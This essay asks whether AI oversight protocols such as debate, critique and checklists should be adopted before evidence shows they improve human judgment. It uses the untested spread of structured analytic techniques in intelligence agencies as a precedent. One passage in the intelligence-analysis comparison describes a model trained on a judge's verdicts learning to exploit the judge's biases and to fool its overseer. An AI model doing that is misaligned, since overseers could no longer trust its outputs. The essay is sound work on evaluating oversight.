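# Should AI oversight protocols be adopted before evidence shows they improve judgment?

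## What an oversight protocol is and what it would mean for one to improve judgment

An oversight protocol is a fixed procedure for helping a judge assess an AI system's output. The judge is a person or sometimes a second, usually weaker, model. Such procedures are part of scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems that outperform them. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, or one attacks the other's answer, before the judge decides. In a critique, an AI system points out possible faults in an output before the judge assesses it. Checklist prompting gives the judge questions or criteria to work through before deciding.

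A team that uses AI can place any of these steps between the system's output and the person who approves it. The step takes time and money, and the team usually has to decide whether to add it before anyone has shown that it improves approvals. In March 2026, *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (2026), a post by gauravanand on Microsoft's Copilot blog, announced that a critique step would become the default in Researcher, an AI agent that writes research reports. One model drafts the report, and a second reviews and improves it before the user sees it. Anthropic, by contrast, replaced most human approvals with an automated check that August in Claude Code, a tool in which an AI system writes software and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Users had been approving 97% of the tool's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude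 Code* (2026).

Some tasks are hard to do but easy to check. Few people could program a robot to do a backflip, but anyone can see whether it landed one. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed debate as a way of supervising AI, focuses on tasks that are also hard to check, because the flaw in an answer is too subtle for a human to detect. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) points out that people most want help from AI in fields where sound human judgment is scarce, yet they need that judgment to tell whether the help is any good.

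A judge in this position has decent reasons to rely on a system that is usually right, but people tend to rely on it too much. They tend to assume that a machine's answer is correct and pay too little attention to signs that it isn't (automation bias), and they favour evidence that fits what they already believe (confirmation bias). The judge has normally read the system's answer before starting to check it, so the belief is already there when checking begins. The system's stated confidence doesn't help much either. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, gave three consumer AI products 60 scenarios in Indian contract law and asked for a verdict and a confidence score out of ten. Meta AI gave a wrong verdict with a confidence of nine or more in 31.7% of the cases, and ChatGPT did so in 6.7%. They instructed the products to answer as a senior jurist and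 reach a definite conclusion, which may have raised the scores, but many real users also ask for definite conclusions.

### One contract, three protocols

Suppose an office manager with no legal training needs to know whether her firm has a contract to buy a machine. The seller offered it by letter on Monday and asked for a reply by post. The firm posted its acceptance on Wednesday. The seller's letter withdrawing the offer arrived on Thursday, and the acceptance reached the seller on Saturday. An AI system's answer is that there is no contract, because the withdrawal arrived before the acceptance. This answer is plausible but wrong. Under the ordinary common-law rule, an acceptance sent by post takes effect when it is posted, and a withdrawal takes effect only when it arrives, so the firm has had a contract since Wednesday.

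With no protocol in place, the manager sees the question and one answer with its reasons. She may ask the system follow-up questions before she decides. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that this arrangement has the structure of consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer to the judge. Researchers often compare debate against consultancy. In many experiments, they tell the consultant which answer to defend and make it the wrong one half the time. An assistant in ordinary use defends the answer it produced itself, which is wrong less often and may be harder to doubt.

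Debate adds an opponent. In Irving and colleagues' version, both systems see the question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. Here one copy of the system defends "no contract" and another defends "contract". The second copy says that the acceptance counted as soon as it was posted. The first replies that this is true only if the seller invited a reply by post. The second quotes Monday's letter, which invited one. The dispute began with law the manager does not know, but it now depends on a fact she can check by reading the letter.

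Irving and colleagues explain the idea with the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether a move by AlphaZero, a program far stronger than any human player, is good. But a second copy of the program can show the best reply, the first can answer that, and when the game is over the novice can count the score. The method depends on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question. It could easily fail in the manager's case. The first copy might assert that modern courts have abandoned the posting rule and the second might deny it, leaving her to choose between two confident statements about law. Debate formats also vary in ways that could matter. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, have both debaters write each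 round at the same time, because earlier work suggested that judges favour whoever speaks second.

For a critique, a model receives the question and the answer and writes down what is wrong with the answer. The manager reads all three texts and decides whether the fault is real and, if so, whether it is serious enough to reject the answer. A good critique here would point out that the answer leaves out when a posted acceptance takes effect. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to write critiques because they reasoned that confirming a fault is easier than finding one, as with bugs in code. Their critic had to name a fault even when the answer was perfect, although they also trained it to estimate whether an answer deserved criticism. Without such a filter, the manager must also tell real faults from invented ones,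 which requires the legal knowledge she lacks.

A lawyer or another AI system can write a checklist. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) instructs a model to write yes-or-no questions suited to the task, usually two to eight, which the judge answers before giving a verdict. In the machine example, they might include "Does the answer state when the acceptance took effect?" and "Does it name the rule it relies on?" The manager sees the question, the answer and the list, and she decides. Recchia and colleagues tried something similar with freelance workers, who judged AI answers on contract law and three other subjects after about 20 minutes of online research. Half of the workers also received AI-written questions to look into, ranked by priority. Such a list directs attention but doesn't supply the missing knowledge. The wrong answer about the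 machine states which letter took effect first, and it could name a rule too, so it would pass a carelessly written checklist.

### Terms and measures

To find out whether any of this helps, experimenters need to know the correct answer, called the ground truth, and hide it from the judge. In the machine example, it is "contract". In harder cases, somebody has to establish it at some expense. For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) adapted contract questions from a guide to the US bar exam, had AI models argue for both answers, and paid three contract attorneys to check every sentence. At least two of the three found a fault in 104 of the 268 sentences. In another 45, only one did, so some of the ground truth is uncertain even after experts check it. Anthropic avoided this problem in a study with 1,053 paid testers by replacing one routine permission request with a plainly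 dangerous command, so nobody could dispute the right verdict.

Accuracy is how close judgments come to the ground truth. If the manager checks 20 answers and gets 14 verdicts right, her accuracy is 70%. Deference is accepting the AI system's answer without an independent check, and it can produce respectable accuracy without any judgment. The first experiment in *Confirmation bias* put questions to people recruited online. The AI model's answer was right on three of the four questions each participant saw, so anyone who always adopted it would have scored 75%. Deference leads to errors when the system is wrong. Anthropic's testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time, and their refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests.

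Noise is unsystematic variation between judgments of the same evidence. For instance, two managers might read the same debate and disagree about whether to approve the answer, or one manager might reach a different verdict when reading it again. Bias, by contrast, pushes verdicts in a consistent direction. A procedure has face validity if it appears to do what it is supposed to do. For example, a checklist drafted by a contract lawyer has face validity before anyone has used it.

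Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of judgments that prove right. If the manager says she is 80% sure of each of 50 verdicts and 40 turn out right, she is well calibrated at that level. Researchers often summarise probability judgments with the Brier score:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of judgments, $p_i$ is the probability the judge gives to a statement such as "the AI's answer is right", and $o_i$ is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. A lower score is better. Suppose the manager reads four AI answers and gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9 that they are right, and the last one is wrong. Her score is (0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.81) / 4, or about 0.24. A colleague who knows only that the system is right three times in four, and writes 0.75 every time without reading the answers, scores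 about 0.19. Both approved all four answers, so their accuracy is the same, but the colleague has the better Brier score. If the manager had given the last answer 0.4, she would have caught the error and scored 0.075.

The Brier score reflects both calibration and the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Some authors add up the squared errors for both possible answers, which doubles every figure for a yes-or-no question, so scores from two studies are directly comparable only if both use the same version. Accuracy and the Brier score can also lead to different conclusions in real studies. In *Confirmation bias*, participants who had read AI-written arguments for both answers were about as accurate as those who had not, but their Brier scores were worse (0.376 against 0.329).

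### Four claims that are easily run together

Someone who proposes a protocol may be claiming that it looks sensible, that users like it, that it changes how they work, or that it makes their verdicts more accurate. Only the last claim is at issue here, but people often treat evidence for the others as evidence for it.

Debate looked sensible from the start, partly because of the comparison with Go and partly because of a mathematical result. Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect play, a judge with limited computing power can settle a far larger class of problems by judging a debate than by checking a single answer. This is a better argument than most procedures have. But the proof assumes ideal debaters and a judge who never errs at the final step, and Irving and colleagues wrote that debate between AI systems before human judges would need extensive testing before anyone could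 trust it.

Users' approval is even weaker evidence that a protocol improves judgment. A manager may like a debate because she feels she has heard both sides, but she could feel that just as strongly when the wrong side has won. One commenter on Microsoft's announcement was already praising "decision-grade intelligence".

Changes in how people work deserve more weight, because a protocol that left the checking unchanged could hardly improve the verdict. In a study by Saunders and colleagues, people given AI critiques of short summaries found about 50% more flaws than people working unaided. But a judge who finds more flaws may reject more good answers as well as more bad ones, so the number of flaws found doesn't show whether the verdicts improved. Measuring extra time spent on a check or extra sources opened has the same limitation.

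To show that a protocol makes verdicts more accurate, researchers must score verdicts against a known truth and compare them with those of judges who worked without the protocol. Microsoft measured the accuracy of reports instead. Researcher's factual accuracy score rose by 2.58 points with the critique step, on a benchmark of 100 research tasks graded by an OpenAI model. This may well mean that fewer errors reach the reader, which would be useful, but it doesn't show whether the reader spots the errors that remain. The better presentation that gauravanand also reports might make them harder to spot. Anthropic did score human verdicts against a known truth. Testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and its automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. But the experiment covered only dangerous commands, so it gives no rate of false alarms, and it tested a replacement for the human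 judge rather than a way to improve her judgment. Carro and colleagues did test whether a protocol improves judgment. They report that human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after reading a debate, while results for weaker model judges were mixed.

### The precedent from intelligence analysis

Intelligence agencies made a similar choice some decades earlier when they adopted structured analytic techniques, step-by-step procedures meant to make an analyst's reasoning explicit and less biased. In one of the best known, analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), the analyst rates each item of evidence against each hypothesis and prefers the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. Like oversight protocols, these techniques are meant to produce better verdicts from people with incomplete knowledge and predictable biases. Agencies required them widely, in the United States under a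 2004 law, when hardly anyone had tested them, and later experiments gave mixed and often disappointing results. The case is unusually informative because both the reasons that persuaded people and the later measurements are on record. The comparison is weak in two ways. First, analysts do face deception, but no adversary had optimised its output against their procedure, since a foreign service cannot try thousands of forgeries on the same analyst and keep whichever kind persuades. A model that learns from a judge's verdicts can do something close to that, and may end up with answers that exploit the judge's biases. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model in training learns to score well with its judge without doing the task better. Second, AI protocols can be used to train the system being judged, which the analysts' techniques never were. Irving and colleagues designed debate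 as a training method, after which the system could simply answer questions without debating. A protocol could therefore be worth adopting because it produces more honest models, even if it did little to help the manager with her contract. Equally, if a protocol that helped her with today's system were used in training, the next system could learn to fool her.

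## How intelligence agencies came to require techniques they had not tested

Richards Heuer was a CIA officer when the agency was arguing over Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer who had defected to the United States in 1964. Several events made Nosenko look like a plant sent to spread disinformation, and Heuer came to think that his colleagues had not looked hard enough for other explanations. He read widely in the psychology of judgment and devised simple aids for analysts, the best known of which is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). Heuer had no training in research methods or statistics, and he ran no experiments to test whether ACH improved analysts' judgments.

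Heuer set out Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) in a chapter of that name in his 1999 book on the psychology of intelligence analysis. He argues that analysts usually pick the answer they suspect is right and then look for evidence that supports it. They nearly always find some, because most evidence fits several explanations. ACH has eight steps meant to prevent this. The analyst lists the possible hypotheses, preferably with colleagues who see the problem differently. She then lists the evidence, including her own assumptions and anything that ought to have happened but didn't. She draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence, and works across each row, marking whether the item is consistent with each hypothesis. After deleting items that don't help to tell the hypotheses apart, she works down the columns. The hypothesis with the fewest inconsistent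 items is probably the most likely. Finally, she checks how far this conclusion depends on a few items, reports the relative likelihood of every hypothesis, and names future events that would suggest she is wrong.

Heuer's example is whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. Saddam Hussein might say one thing and do another, so his public statement on the matter gets the same mark under every hypothesis and has no value as evidence. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents do count, because they are more likely if Iraq is planning an attack.

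In the chapter, Heuer calls ACH a "surprisingly effective, proven process", but he names no study that proved it and says he made up the evidence in the Iraqi table. He also says the method rests on insights from cognitive psychology. Psychologists had documented confirmation bias, the problem he was trying to solve, but they had not shown that filling in a table would reduce it.

### From a desk method to an official standard

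After the agencies failed to foresee the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, William Colby, the director of central intelligence, asked his staff for a standing way to challenge the consensus. Their November 1974 proposal drew mainly on interviews with senior managers. It considered whether the agencies could feasibly appoint a permanent devil's advocate, whose job would be to argue against the prevailing view. Most of the managers opposed the idea, and the plan lapsed.

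The pressure was much greater after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the invasion of Iraq in 2003. American agencies had judged that Iraq held chemical and biological weapons, but inspectors found no stockpiles. Critics blamed both failures partly on unchallenged assumptions, and techniques for challenging assumptions were already available. In *Continuous Learning in the DI* (2004), a CIA review of analysts' working methods, the agency's head of analysis promised to learn from mistakes by, among other things, "employing contrarian analyses".

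The U.S. Congress's *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004* gave the new Director of National Intelligence 180 days to make someone responsible for ensuring that agencies conduct "alternative analysis", also known as red-team analysis, "as appropriate". Another section requires regular reviews of finished intelligence papers, which should cover whether the papers describe their sources properly, express uncertainty and include alternative analyses where appropriate. Many accounts overstate these requirements by saying that the Act made structured techniques compulsory. Neither section names ACH or any other structured technique, and an agency could have complied by asking a second team to argue the opposite case in whatever way it liked. The section on alternative analysis also called for a report on how the agencies were carrying it out, but did not require them to show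 that it made their judgments more accurate.

The techniques spread through training. In 2005 the Sherman Kent School, where the CIA trains its analysts, published *A Tradecraft Primer*, which taught ACH and other techniques. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a 2016 study by Artner, Girven and Bruce for the research organisation RAND, describes the primer's three families of techniques. Diagnostic techniques make assumptions and arguments explicit, contrarian techniques challenge current thinking, and imaginative techniques encourage new perspectives and scenarios. In 2008 the Defense Intelligence Agency published a companion volume for military analysts, also called *A Tradecraft Primer*. Its foreword presents structured techniques as one of the best ways to meet the Director's new standards, and says that the more techniques analysts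 use on a problem, the more confidence they will have in their assessments. This may well be true, but more confidence is an improvement only if the assessments also become more accurate.

Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the Director issued in June 2007, set the first analytic standards for all the agencies. Congress had not mentioned structured techniques, but the directive required analysts to use appropriate ones routinely, which turned a general duty to consider alternatives into a duty to use a particular set of tools. The directive now in force, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), requires "reasoning techniques and practical mechanisms that reveal and mitigate bias" and doesn't name structured techniques. By then, though, the primers and introductory courses had been teaching structured techniques for a decade as the way to deal with bias.

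### What counted as evidence

When Congress acted in 2004, the little experimental evidence available was mixed. In January 2000, Robert Folker, an Air Force sergeant, published two small controlled experiments with analysts from joint intelligence centres, which serve regional military commands. According to Artner and colleagues, structured hypothesis testing markedly improved accuracy in one experiment and had little effect in the other. The Mitre Corporation, a research contractor, tested ACH and reported in 2004 that it reduced confirmation bias only in people without a professional background in intelligence.

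Folker's results could reasonably have persuaded an agency to run more experiments, especially to find out why the method helped on one problem and not the other. But people who cited the paper tended to remember the better result. A notice by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, reported that Folker had compared a structured approach with less formal ones and "found that it offered significant advantages". Folker himself drew a broad conclusion from weak evidence, since he had run only two small experiments and their results differed. He had asked whether intelligence analysis is an art, in which case agencies should find the people with the best intuition, or a science, in which case they should train everyone in methods. He decided that it has a neglected scientific side and would benefit from more structure.

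Advocates relied more on the design of the techniques. Heuer and Randolph Pherson, a retired analyst, wrote in their 2011 handbook that a technique has face validity if it is designed to counter a proven problem in human thinking and appears to succeed. But an analyst's impression that Analysis of Competing Hypotheses has worked adds little to the case based on its design, just as a manager's satisfaction with a debate doesn't show that the right side won.

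Analysts and managers also reported good experiences. Some regional offices told Artner and colleagues that they used the techniques widely on hard questions for senior readers, with good results. These reports deserve some weight, since experienced people can often tell when a procedure is useless. However, intelligence analysts seldom get quick, clear feedback on whether a procedure made their judgments more accurate. Artner and colleagues add that the agencies' investment of time and money in the techniques suggests that their experience had been positive. That may be so, but agencies may also have invested for other reasons, such as pressure from Congress.

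Stephen Coulthart, a scholar of intelligence analysis, published a more systematic assessment in 2017. He evaluated twelve core techniques and rated both ACH and devil's advocacy favourably. This is probably the best evidence an advocate could cite. But his ratings can't be more reliable than the studies behind them, and several of the main experiments on ACH had not yet been published. Artner and colleagues cite academic research showing that devil's advocacy doesn't necessarily make people re-examine their assumptions and sometimes makes them more confident in their original view.

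### The RAND pilot

Artner and colleagues tried to find out what the techniques contributed to actual intelligence papers. They interviewed managers and specialists in analytic methods, held a focus group with analysts, and read 63 documents. These were 29 long CIA assessments from two weeks in July 2014, 14 National Intelligence Council papers from the same month, and a random sample of 20 CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency papers from 2013. Although the papers were written six or seven years after the 2007 directive, only 18 of the 63 showed any use of a structured technique. Others may have used one without saying so, but the researchers thought this unlikely in most cases because nearly all the CIA assessments described their research design.

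The papers that used a technique considered a broader range of outcomes than the rest, which mostly assumed that current trends would continue. They also tended to separate assumptions from judgments more clearly. The broader range was almost automatic, because the most common technique in the sample was the alternative scenario, which involves describing more than one outcome. Nobody had assigned the techniques at random, so analysts may have used them on more open questions, or better analysts may have used them more often. The reviewers could also see which papers had used a technique when they judged their quality.

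The pilot did not examine accuracy. Artner and colleagues said it could not support definitive conclusions and offered it as a model for larger reviews. They also proposed controlled experiments comparing analysts who used a technique with analysts who didn't. The agencies did not fund a continuation.

### Heuer's reply and the goodness heuristic

In August 2010, contributors to an online discussion of the International Association for Intelligence Education suggested testing ACH. Heuer replied that common sense was enough to support two claims about it: that assessing how evidence conflicts with hypotheses will generally improve analysis, and that starting with a set of hypotheses will, on average, lead to better analysis than weighing the pros and cons of a single one. He doubted that a high-quality test of either claim was feasible. If a test did not replicate exactly how the agencies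 use ACH, he would be inclined to ignore it and "stick with my common sense judgment".

Heuer supported research on analysts' reasoning and had urged the agencies to invest in it. In 2009 he pointed out that no part of the intelligence community had the charter or the resources to test structured techniques systematically. His worry about the realism of experiments was also fair, because most have tested people working alone, while agencies intend many of the techniques for groups. Artner and colleagues make the same criticism.

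Hardly any experiment could meet his condition. In his own chapter, he leaves the notation in the table to personal preference and tells analysts to make the decision themselves rather than take it from the table. Two offices could therefore use ACH quite differently while both following the instructions, and its defenders can blame any disappointing result on incorrect use. The Defense Intelligence Agency left itself a similar defence when it wrote that success would depend largely on the "fidelity" with which analysts used its techniques. The same problem can arise with an AI oversight protocol if its designers don't specify in advance what counts as using it properly.

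David Mandel, a psychologist at Canada's defence research agency, calls the underlying habit the goodness heuristic: people examine an idea in their heads, find that it seems good, and act as if it were good. Mandel objects that most ideas that seem good fail when researchers test them, so a favourable first impression should leave people much less confident than it usually does. ACH makes an especially good first impression because each of its steps addresses a familiar human error.

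Even without a structured technique, analysts compare explanations, question sources and argue with colleagues. The related belief that an imperfect technique is still better than nothing rests on the assumption that they would otherwise rely on intuition alone. A technique takes time away from this ordinary careful work, and it could disrupt good reasoning or make people too sure of the result. An imperfect technique could therefore be worse than none, and thinking about its design can't settle whether it is.

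### Why the techniques lasted without tests

After 2004 the agencies had to show their overseers that they had changed. An agency could easily present training as proof that it was making analysis more rigorous. Accuracy is much harder to report, because somebody has to wait for the outcome, decide what the analyst actually predicted, and avoid rewarding people who answered only easy questions. The Director's office and individual agencies graded samples of finished papers, but Artner and colleagues found that these reviews did not look specifically at structured techniques or try to assess accuracy, although accuracy was one of the official standards.

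This way of showing rigour has since become more formal. A 2022 law, amended in December 2025, provides for annual training in the analytic standards and a report on that training. The standards cover much more than structured techniques, and there are good reasons to teach them. But an agency can train every analyst every year without learning whether their judgments have improved. Similarly, a company can report how many AI outputs went through a critique step without knowing whether that step improved judgment.

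Structured techniques also spread by imitation. Once the most powerful American agencies had endorsed them, others had reason to adopt them even without evidence, because nobody wanted to fall behind what looked like best practice. Agencies that work together also benefit from a shared vocabulary, which the Defense Intelligence Agency gave as one of the purposes of its primer. The techniques spread to allied services and into university courses. Most of these organisations were following the same few agencies, though from outside they could appear to have reached the same conclusion independently.

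Most of the people who taught the techniques were government employees, and some were entrepreneurs. They tended to be former analysts who could explain a method well, but few had the research background to test one, and the agencies provided little money for others to do it. Many organisations hardly changed their course material over the years.

### What practitioners valued

Many practitioners would say accuracy is the wrong test, or at least not the only one. A written record of hypotheses and evidence shows readers how an analyst reached a conclusion, so readers with different information can challenge it. It also gives the analyst an audit trail if the issue becomes controversial. Using a technique in a group can bring in colleagues with different backgrounds and produce ideas that one person would have missed. An experiment that scored only the final conclusion would not measure these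 benefits.

Practitioners also disagree with some researchers about what particular techniques are for. When the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported in 2005 that developing scenarios had made people's predictions less accurate, Heuer and Pherson answered that the agencies use scenarios to outline several futures a policymaker may have to deal with, not to predict which will happen. Artner and colleagues compare this kind of intelligence to the work of football scouts, who help a coach beat the other team but don't have to forecast the score.

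These are reasonable aims, and for some readers they may matter more than a small gain in accuracy. An official who reopens a question two years later needs to know which assumptions the first verdict depended on, even if the technique did not improve that verdict. But whether a technique achieves these aims also has to be tested, and the RAND pilot found mixed results. In the 2013 sample, most of the scenario papers did not explain how the scenarios had been developed, and few gave concrete signs that would show which scenario was becoming more likely. Nearly all interviewees also said that many analysts found the techniques too time-consuming. The agencies had also promised more than transparency. They taught the techniques as a defence against bias and a way to avoid another failure like the one over Iraqi weapons, and a clear audit trail is not evidence that the techniques do either.

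### The call for testing and what followed

Heuer made his 2009 remark about the missing charter to a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science. Others urged the committee to support wider use of structured techniques, but its report, *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011), didn't. The report raised several objections to ACH, including that the method gives no weight to how plausible each hypothesis was before the evidence came in. The committee recommended that agencies evaluate all methods by their plausibility in light of basic science and by their performance "in conditions as close as possible to those faced by analysts". It thus treated Heuer's point about realism as a reason for better tests. The committee thought well of prediction markets, in which people trade on the outcome of future events, but still wanted agencies to evaluate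 them systematically before relying on them.

The government later funded a great deal of research on judgment, most of it on forecasting. Researchers ran tournaments in which people gave probabilities for world events, then scored their answers. Structured techniques got much less attention from the agencies that required them. When Artner and colleagues interviewed officials in 2014, none of the officials' agencies routinely measured how often analysts used the techniques or the techniques' effect on the quality of analysis. Outside researchers did most of the experimental work on ACH, with largely disappointing results.

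RAND returned to the subject in May 2026 with *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026), which proposes combining forecasting methods with scenario planning, red-team analysis and other structured techniques. It presents forecasting as a way to complement established practice rather than replace it, so fifteen years after the council's report the techniques are still the base to which other methods are added. The proposal could still help agencies test the techniques. If analysts attached probabilities to clearly worded questions, an agency could later give each paper a Brier score and compare papers that used a structured technique with papers that didn't. It would have to assign the technique at random, or the comparison would have the same weakness as the 2016 pilot.

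## What experiments on these techniques found

Heuer let analysts choose the notation in his table, but later handbooks and software turned the table into a score. An analyst using this form of ACH rates how well each item of evidence fits each hypothesis, from 2 (highly consistent) through 0 (neutral or not applicable) to −2 (highly inconsistent). She removes the items that don't help tell the hypotheses apart. She then adds up only the negative ratings for each hypothesis and treats the hypothesis with the least inconsistency as the most likely.

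### What the scoring rule does with supporting evidence

Suppose hypotheses A and B are each rated on five items of evidence, with A getting {2, 2, 2, 2, −2} and B getting {0, 0, 1, 0, −1}. Four items fit A very well and one counts strongly against it, while the evidence for and against B is weak. The inconsistency score counts only the negative ratings, so B wins with −1 to A's −2, despite the eight points in A's favour.

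Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, uses all five items. It starts with the odds of A against B before the evidence came in. It then multiplies them, for each item, by the probability of seeing that item if A is true divided by the probability of seeing it if B is true. Say that A and B start out equally likely, that four of the items are each twice as likely under A as under B, and that the remaining one is half as likely. If the items are independent of each other, the calculation is:

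$$\frac{P(A \mid E)}{P(B \mid E)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \prod_{i=1}^{5} \frac{P(e_i \mid A)}{P(e_i \mid B)} = 1 \times 2^4 \times \frac{1}{2} = 8$$

The odds are 8 to 1 for A. If A and B are the only possibilities, A has a probability of about 89%, and ACH gives the wrong answer.

These ratios are illustrative, because ACH has no rule for turning "highly inconsistent" into a probability. If the item against A were a hundred times less likely under A than under B, the odds would favor B by 100 to 16, or about six to one, and the inconsistency scores also favor B. So the scoring rule works well when one item nearly rules out a hypothesis. The philosopher Karl Popper made a similar point about scientific laws when he argued that a single black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, however many white swans people have seen. Few intelligence questions can be settled by one observation.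 A single report can seldom establish whether a country is building a nuclear weapon, because the report may be mistaken or have an innocent explanation.

The coarse scale can also add noise to judgments. For example, three analysts might agree that five items count mildly against A and that three items count more heavily against B. All three give A a total of −5. Ann rates each item against B as −2, for a total of −6, and prefers A. Ben rates two of them as −2 and one as −1, which produces a tie. Carol keeps −2 for extreme cases, so she rates each as −1, for a total of −3, and prefers B. They agree about the evidence and differ only about where "inconsistent" (−1) ends and "highly inconsistent" (−2) begins.

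None of this proves that analysts who use ACH do worse than those who don't. ACH users might use the table to organise their thoughts and overrule the total when it looks implausible, which Heuer allowed.

### Fifty analysts and four tribes

The most informative experiment took place at a British intelligence organisation. Mandel and the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, with colleagues, randomly divided 50 analysts on a training course into two groups of 25. One group had a half-day of ACH training and then instructions to follow its eight steps. The other group could approach the task however they liked and learned ACH only after the experiment. Everyone worked alone, on paper. Most were junior, with an average age of 28 and an average of 14 months in the job.

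The analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. The Acanda made up 5% of the region's population, the Bango 20%, the Conda 30% and the Dengo 45%. For each tribe, the analysts saw what percentage of members had each of 12 characteristics, such as being employed, speaking a particular language or wearing traditional clothing. They also saw which of the 12 the man had, based on answers they could take as true because, in the story, he had received a truth serum. If the characteristics are independent within each tribe, Bayes' rule gives a 46% chance that he was Conda, 31% Dengo, 15% Bango and 8% Acanda. The researchers used these percentages as the correct answers.

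Each analyst gave a probability for each of the four tribes. The researchers then calculated the mean absolute error, the average distance between an analyst's four figures and the correct ones. It was 0.26 in the ACH group and 0.21 in the control group. Both groups did better than random numbers, which would have produced an error of 0.33, but worse than they would have done by ignoring everything about the man. Giving every tribe 25% would have produced an error of about 0.14, and giving each tribe its share of the population would have produced an error of about 0.10.

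Much of the error arose because the analysts' probabilities added up to more than 1. The man had to belong to exactly one tribe, so each analyst's four probabilities should have totaled 1, but the average total was 1.77 with ACH and 1.54 without it. People often make this mistake when they judge possibilities one at a time, since each can look fairly plausible by itself, and ACH has no step that would catch it. When the researchers adjusted every analyst's probabilities to add up to 1, the difference in error between the groups shrank to 0.01.

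The unadjusted difference in error was 0.04 before rounding, with a p-value of .14, which means that if ACH had no effect, a difference at least this large would still turn up in about one such experiment in seven. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.02 to 0.11, or from a reduction of about a tenth of the control group's error to an increase of about half. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that ACH does harm, although its authors lean that way when they warn that the technique can impede the quality of assessments. It does make a large benefit on this task unlikely, and agencies would need a large benefit to justify training everybody.

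The researchers also tested how well analysts ranked the hypotheses, which a defender of ACH could fairly say is the method's purpose, rather than producing precise probabilities. They compared each analyst's order of the four tribes with the correct order. The average correlation was .29 with ACH and .24 without it. The uncertainty around both figures is so wide that the study could easily have missed a real benefit or harm to ranking.

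The ACH group was much better at judging which evidence was useful. The analysts rated how useful each of the 12 characteristics was for identifying the tribe, and the researchers compared these ratings with how much each characteristic really improves the chance of a correct identification. The average correlation was .68 in the ACH group and .17 in the control group. This is a very large effect, and the kind of improvement Heuer hoped for. But it didn't lead to better verdicts, so a test of this step alone would have made ACH look like a success. In the control group, the analysts who judged usefulness well also tended to have smaller errors (a correlation of −.42), while in the ACH group there was almost no such relationship (−.10). The researchers had not predicted this pattern, so it should be replicated before anyone builds a theory on it. One possible explanation is that ACH makes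 people look hard at each item of evidence but gives them a poor rule for combining the items.

The experiment used only one artificial problem, with one set of correct answers that depend on the independence assumption. An experiment with 25 people in each group will often miss a moderate effect. The analysts' answers also contained very little information about which tribes were more likely than others, which made any difference between the groups harder to detect.

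In response to the criticism that their test problems are artificial, the researchers argue that real problems are messier, and that a method that fails on a neat problem is unlikely to succeed on a messy one. They may be right, but this isn't certain. An analyst who converts exact percentages into five coarse ratings loses information, but ordinary intelligence work doesn't provide exact percentages in the first place. The American government's primer recommends ACH for large amounts of data, and a table may help more with 60 conflicting reports than with 12 characteristics that fit on one page.

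### What the analysts did with the eight steps

The same 50 analysts also explained their reasoning in writing. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) coded these notes in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*. They note in a footnote that the 2018 paper had already reported the same analysts' answers to the probability questions. The two papers therefore describe one experiment and are not two independent failures of ACH.

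The notes show how much the training changed the way analysts worked. The totals vary because some untrained analysts wrote too little for the researchers to classify.

| What the analyst did | ACH group | Untrained group |
|---|---|---|
| Identified all four hypotheses | 23 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Identified all 12 items of evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Put the information into a table or list | 25 of 25 | 20 of 25 |
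| Considered which items told the tribes apart | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Relied only on inconsistent evidence | 5 of 25 | 0 of 20 |
| Checked how sensitive the conclusion was | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched earlier ratings | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Chose the correct tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

The ACH group was more thorough on several counts, and a manager would probably have preferred its notes. But the two groups chose the correct tribe about equally often, and not much more often than the one time in four expected from guessing. Sixteen of the untrained analysts drew a table without being told to, and 14 of those put the hypotheses in columns and the evidence in rows, as Heuer recommends. Training has less room to help if analysts already do much of what it teaches.

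Only three people in the ACH group used the tribes' shares of the population, compared with 13 in the untrained group. This is probably the clearest case of the technique making analysts' reasoning worse. The National Research Council had criticised ACH for neglecting this kind of information.

Only five of the 25 followed the scoring rule. Nineteen added up the supporting evidence as well as the conflicting evidence, which is closer to what Bayes' rule would recommend. There are other signs that people resist the rule. According to Dhami and colleagues, a 2007 study found that army intelligence officers were reluctant to use ACH even after training and repeated instructions. UK Defence Intelligence also changed the method in its handbook, so that its analysts score how likely each item of evidence would be if the hypothesis were true and then add up all the scores.

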